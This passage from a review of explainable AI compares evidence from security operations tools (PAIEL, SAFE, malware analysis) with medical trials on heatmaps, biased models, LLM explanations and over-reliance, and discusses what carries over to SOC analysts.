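Some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean something other than fidelity to the classifier. In *PAIEL*, Kaneko, Okada and colleagues (2026) explain single packets from the networks that control equipment in buildings. Their software extracts the packet's fields, looks up the requested operation in a database built from the protocol's specification, and retrieves and condenses related passages. A language model then writes the explanation.

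The specification helps the language model get details right. One packet contained the entry "Record Data: 12". The model wrote that the data was 12 bytes long when it lacked the specification, but correctly explained that 12 was the value to be written to a file when it had it.

Kaneko and colleagues calculate

faithfulness = statements that the retrieved text supports / all statements in the explanation

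PAIEL scored 0.876, compared with 0.844 for ordinary retrieval without the database. The formula for this score does not include the detector that raised the alert, so an explanation could get a perfect score by describing the packet correctly without giving the reason for the alert.

Seven SOC analysts compared PAIEL with a language model that had no reference material. They rated PAIEL higher for helping them understand an event's impact quickly (4.57 out of 5, against 3.86). They rated it slightly lower for telling normal from abnormal traffic (3.29, against 3.43), which is the decision a triage analyst has to make. Kaneko and colleagues collected only these ratings and comments and did not count correct decisions.

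Researchers also use language models to grade explanations, but these models can give higher scores than human experts do. In *ExAI5G* (2026), which covers attacks on 5G networks, a language model gave explanations average scores of 3.9 to 4.6 out of 5 for how well they supported action, while two human experts gave 3.3 to 4.1.

### Explanations tied to the code

A static analyser uses fixed rules to search source code for vulnerabilities, so there is already a record of why it raised a warning. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFE, a tool that leaves detection to the analyser and uses a language model only to explain the result. The model must first look up the rule that triggered the warning and read the code where untrusted data enters and where it could do harm. The explanation links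 to those lines so that a developer can check it.

The trial compared this version with SAFE's predecessor, whose language model received only the warning and a code snippet. The 24 participants included ten software developers and one security engineer, and 14 had never used a static analyser. Each participant used both versions, with 15 minutes and five warnings per version, to decide whether each warning was real and propose a fix.

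| Measure | Earlier version | Code-grounded version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Correct fixes for real vulnerabilities | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Minutes per warning | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Usability (0–100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

Only the difference in usability is statistically significant. The fixes may well have improved, but the trial is too small for us to be sure. Neither version led to good verdicts. Five of the ten warnings were real, so someone who called every warning real would have been right half the time. The scores count "unsure" as wrong, and without those answers they rise to 56% and 63%. Participants completed only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, usually two or three with each version. Johnson and colleagues rightly treat the result for verdicts as uninformative, not as proof that the versions are equally good.

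Trust hardly changed, although the new explanations were easier to check. In interviews, participants said their trust depended on their own reading of the code, and the links took them to the right place quickly. Twenty of the 24 wanted developers to still make the final judgement.

The trial did not test the analyser's warnings without an added explanation. The two versions also had different screen layouts, which may account for some of the improvement. The same team's preliminary study did compare a prototype with an ordinary analyser, using screenshots and 20 participants. The ten who started with the prototype judged 52% of warnings correctly with it and 56% with the ordinary analyser. The ten who started with the ordinary analyser judged 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with the ordinary analyser. Neither difference was significant, but 13 of the 20 participants preferred the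 prototype.

That study also found that the fixed structure of the prototype's explanations sometimes led the language model to explain a false alarm as though it were a real vulnerability, since asking a model why code is vulnerable presupposes that it is.

### Over-reliance among novices and experts

Research on automation distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. In Bono's trial, omissions rose by 29 percentage points, while the rise in commissions was small and could have been due to chance. The difference may arise because it takes more effort to check that an email is safe than that it is malicious. An analyst can confirm that an email is malicious by finding one bad link, but to confirm that it is safe, they have to rule out every kind of attack.

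Other studies support this interpretation. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

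The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from over-relying on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found over-reliance in nine studies and none in four others. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. This suggests that professionals are less likely to over-rely on AI, but Bono's participants were professionals with a realistic task and a financial reason to be careful, and they still missed nearly half of the threats marked safe. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which security professionals did not benefit from generative AI and did not recognise its errors. They add that training people about AI's risks has not removed the problem.

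Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, but gives no separate figures for them. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides better data. It studies reverse engineering, in which people work out what a program does from its compiled code. The 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs, with a language model available for one of them, chosen at random. With the model's help, novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. Experts gained little, and made-up details in the model's output sometimes harmed their work, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

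Novices may therefore gain the most on average, even if they are also the most easily misled. That gain depends on how often the language model is right. Basque and colleagues found that the model was most useful for well-known algorithms and got worse on large or unfamiliar code, where it hurt people who relied on it too much. Malware authors can deliberately make their code large and unfamiliar.

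Novices may also overestimate how much they understand. In *REx86* (2025), students analysed malware with either a specially trained language model or the general model it was built from. Those with the specially trained model reported a better understanding of individual lines of code, but not of what the program did overall.

The field study by Banstola and colleagues is more encouraging, since analysts rejected the assistant's verdict on about a third of tickets. But managers had selected these analysts for their experience, and the researchers had briefed them on the assistant's limits, so new staff might have agreed with the assistant more often.

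Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but Singh and colleagues warn that delaying recommendations can lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. ContextBuddy instead shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Both approaches require the analyst to work through every alert, which loses much of the time that automation saves. A SOC that doesn't have time for this could at least measure over-reliance with Bono's method, by occasionally planting a known phishing email with a false "safe" verdict and counting how many analysts catch it.

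## What clinicians need and whether explanations help them

Few security trials compare analysts who see a verdict and an explanation with analysts who see only the verdict. Medical researchers have made this comparison much more often, usually with professionals from the relevant field. Clinicians also ask for many of the same things as security staff.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in training. The researchers asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine a tool that predicted a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians to imagine one that gave a high-risk score to a patient who seemed generally well. Most of the ten already knew a fair amount about machine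 learning, so their wishes may not be typical.

The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They did not expect a perfect model, but they wanted to know when it was likely to fail, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history. The interviews covered five kinds of information:

- **The measurements behind the prediction.** Clinicians would compare these with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the model.
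- **Certainty.** Some suggested that the tool should report only predictions it was very sure of, because staff already receive too many alarms.
- **Changes over time.** Intensive care staff wanted to see which change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction.
- **Similar patients.** These could help with finding a diagnosis, but not in an emergency.
- **A familiar line of reasoning.** A senior emergency clinician said that an unexplained conflict between the model and the current protocol would make staff nervous.

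Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that an explanation should suit the setting, help staff decide what to do next, and change only when something clinically relevant changes. Highlighting a patient's age, for instance, is useless if the next step is the same at every age.

Later work reports similar findings. In the studies that *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* reviews, health professionals cared more about explanations of single decisions than about how the model works overall. They mostly wanted to know which features the model used and how much each one mattered. In *Explainable AI*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) asked 39 clinicians, developers and theorists to help define an explanation in medical AI. Many objected that the definition depends on who needs the explanation and why. The final definition covers how a model works, what it is for and why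 it gave a particular output, but not whether the output is right.

| Need | Clinicians | Security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a second opinion | The measurements behind the prediction | Known indicators of attack, and raw evidence they can check at a glance |
| Uncertainty | A certainty score, perhaps as a threshold for alarms | A confidence score for ranking alerts, though it cannot settle whether one is real |
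| The course of events | Changes in the patient's condition | A timeline that links alerts |
| A next step | A test, a treatment or a visit to the bedside | Recommended actions, which some consider risky |
| Similar cases | Useful for diagnosis, but not when minutes count | Popular, especially recent cases from the same organisation |

Clinicians and security analysts differ mainly in how much context they already have. Intensive care staff know why a patient is there, and Tonekaboni and colleagues advise against explanations that repeat it. A security triage analyst often doesn't know who owns a machine or what it is for, so that information may be the most useful part of an explanation.

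### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heatmap. Saporta and colleagues tested whether seven heatmap methods, applied to several neural networks, highlight the disease in chest X-rays. They compared the heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts and a benchmark set by radiologists. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the radiologists, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

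Results for breast X-rays are also modest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, describes a benchmark that checks whether the strongest point of a heatmap falls on the lesion. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, where 1 means a hit every time. None of the 14 studies measured whether explanations helped the people reading the scans.

These tests check whether a heatmap highlights the right part of the image, which may differ from the part the network used. If the network relied on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag and fail the test. A low score can therefore mean either a poor explanation method or a badly trained network.

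Some newer networks avoid part of this problem because they produce the map as they classify. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that scores each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the scores, so the map shows which patches the network used. On the ten findings in Saporta and colleagues' dataset, it separated X-rays with and without a finding almost as well as an ordinary network (0.907 against 0.908, where 1 is perfect). On a wider set of 14 findings, it caught 76.3% of the positive cases, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary network, but raised slightly fewer false alarms. Although the map is faithful to the network, the network can still rely on the wrong patches, and radiologists were substantially better at locating the findings.

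### The JAMA experiment with biased models

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and a team at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help clinicians make decisions. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

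Each clinician first judged two patients without AI. They then judged six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The biased models relied on irrelevant information. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, and the heatmaps highlighted signs such as low bone density. A clinician who understood such a heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction.

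| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for this effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Even if they recovered 7.2 points, clinicians would have done better without a model.

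Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Heatmaps make this difficult. On a chest X-ray, the ribs lie over the lungs, so highlighted bone can look like highlighted lung. Clinicians also had little reason to suspect that the classifier was using a shortcut. In Adebayo and colleagues' trial with dog photographs, people who had not been warned did not reject a faulty classifier either.

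The experiment used written cases, so no patient's health depended on the answers. Half of the predictions came from biased models. The only explanations tested were heatmaps. A sentence such as "this model gives everyone over 80 a high score" might have worked better, but someone would have to discover the bias before writing it.

### Accuracy in newer studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that predictions make clinicians more accurate and that explanations add little on average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, much as ProtoPNet does with birds, and showed these comparisons as its explanation. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without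 the model, 15.7 days with its predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. Only the improvement from adding predictions was statistically significant.

The effect of explanations varied widely around the average. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including the clinicians' experience, predicted which ones would. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a small average benefit.

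*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect. But this count includes studies that attribute the benefit of the prediction to the explanation. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons were right about 82.5% of brain scans without AI, 87.7% with predictions alone, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The difference between the last two was not significant. The studies were also generally weak, with a median of ten clinicians and a high risk of bias in about 60% of them.

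The most realistic study in the review gave 45 emergency physicians a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their actual work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* makes a fairer comparison, between AI with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Outside medicine, a 2022 meta-analysis cited by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that AI assistance improved people's decisions but explanations had no additional effect. That analysis was done before explanations written by language models were common.

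### Trust and over-reliance

Explanations affect how clinicians feel about a model more often than they affect accuracy, but not consistently. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found an increase. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found an increase in only four of seven imaging studies. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study became slightly more confident in their own estimates but did not trust the model more.

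A good explanation should lower clinicians' trust when the AI's advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes two studies in which trust fell when the AI explained wrong advice. Only six of Ud Din and colleagues' 51 studies explicitly tested how explanations affect safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Explanations made clinicians safer in two of the six, did harm in two, made no difference in one, and had mixed results in one. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. The two designs that improved safety were both specifically meant to prevent over-reliance, one by making the decision less automatic and the other by presenting contrasting explanations.

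Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The study did not test explanations, but it shows how much over-reliance an explanation may have to overcome.

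Explanations can also improve accuracy without helping people recognise mistakes. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate because people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. More reliance improves accuracy only when the advice is better than the person's own judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

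### Step-by-step explanations from a language model

The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases, with scans. The first group had no AI. The second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the fourth saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

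Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. The second difference is the relevant one for judging explanations, but its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be negligible.

The step-by-step advice was also right more often than the plain diagnosis (80% of cases compared with 75%). The step-by-step group still did better when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. But they found no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. They note that this check leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

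They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. Their figures support this when it is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed the plain diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time, the step-by-step version 30% of the time, and the list 63% to 80% of the time. The step-by-step version was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so these comparisons are uncertain. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to notice.

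The form of an explanation may matter because some forms are easier to check. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, one kind of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but not how the system had combined them into a cancer stage. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that checkable explanations led people to look for the evidence in chest X-rays. The AI gave everyone wrong advice on the same six of the 24 images, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a difficult image.

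### When the model withholds a prediction

Some of Tonekaboni and colleagues' clinicians wanted a tool to report only its high-confidence predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 259 clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and six with it. For one group, the tool withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

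The results below cover only the conditions for which the tool had, or would have had, a prediction to withhold.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have thought a withheld prediction meant that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment can do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. The tool also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real tool would have to estimate its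 own uncertainty and would show some wrong predictions.

### Should validation replace explanations?

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explanations of single decisions cannot justify trust in a medical model. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's decision, but not what in that part mattered. Clinicians tend to fill this gap by assuming that the model relied on the same features they would have. The explanation may also be wrong in ways that nobody can detect from the explanation alone. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a decision is right.

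Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues), that is, testing the model on new patients both from the hospitals that supplied the training data and from elsewhere. They still think explanations can help during development, when engineers can look for faults across many cases. The JAMA experiment, published two years later, supports their doubts, since the heatmap showed the fault but clinicians mostly did not benefit.

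One reply is that validation gives an average, while a clinician has to decide about one patient. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed did not consider overall accuracy sufficient for this reason. A clinician who knows that a model is 95% accurate still can't tell which patients are in the 5% it gets wrong. An explanation helps with this only if people can use it to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and most trials have not found that they can. A well-tested certainty score is a more direct solution, although the withholding experiment shows that even a signal of uncertainty can mislead people.

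*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* is more favourable to explanations. It argues that they help specialists notice when a model relies on shortcuts and step in, and that clinicians with explainable tools often do better than either clinicians alone or opaque models alone. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because the clinicians with explainable tools also saw the model's prediction. The review also warns that a persuasive but wrong explanatory image can make people overconfident.

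People can misread an interpretable model or find it unhelpful, so the fault may not lie only with post-hoc methods, which supporters of interpretable models would blame. Nicolson and colleagues used an interpretable model and found no significant benefit from its explanations.

The best argument for explanations is accountability. Patients and colleagues ask why a doctor made a decision, and a validation study does not show which measurements mattered for a particular patient. A faithful explanation may therefore be worth providing even if it doesn't make the doctor more accurate. Accountability is a different aim from protecting patients against the model's mistakes, and developers should not present success at one as success at the other.

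### What carries over to security

The disappointing results probably apply to security more than the good ones do. Heatmaps added little even though radiologists can check them quickly, so analysts are unlikely to gain more from highlighted features that take longer to check. But most of the medical trials tested heatmaps, so they provide less evidence about explanations that link to a log entry or screenshot.

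Clinicians can learn when to trust a tool more easily than security analysts can, because they often find out what happened to the patient. Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues said they would keep using a tool if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. In the withholding experiment, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before regained all of their lost accuracy, while the others regained only a quarter. The experienced group was also older and included more doctors, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference. An analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may hear about the attack months later or never, so a SOC that wants its analysts to learn from outcomes would have to tell them how past alerts turned out.

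Validation, the alternative Ghassemi and colleagues propose, is less dependable in security because attackers adapt. A validation result for a model that reads medical scans stays useful while patients and scanners remain similar. But a malware detector that passed validation in spring may miss much of what arrives in autumn, so a SOC has to repeat the tests with recent attacks. Explanations do not solve this problem, since attackers can interfere with them too.

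Security analysts also face far more cases than clinicians. At the American supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, a team of nine received 24,000 alerts on even its quietest day. If all nine spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, they would have about 11 seconds per alert. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per image with predictions alone and 19.6 seconds with predictions and explanations. That difference was not significant and would hardly matter in a clinic, but an extra 2.4 seconds on each of 24,000 alerts would add 16 hours of work a day. Analysts in a SOC have time to read explanations only for the few alerts that remain after automatic filtering, so explanations cannot help them notice an attack that the filter has already discarded.
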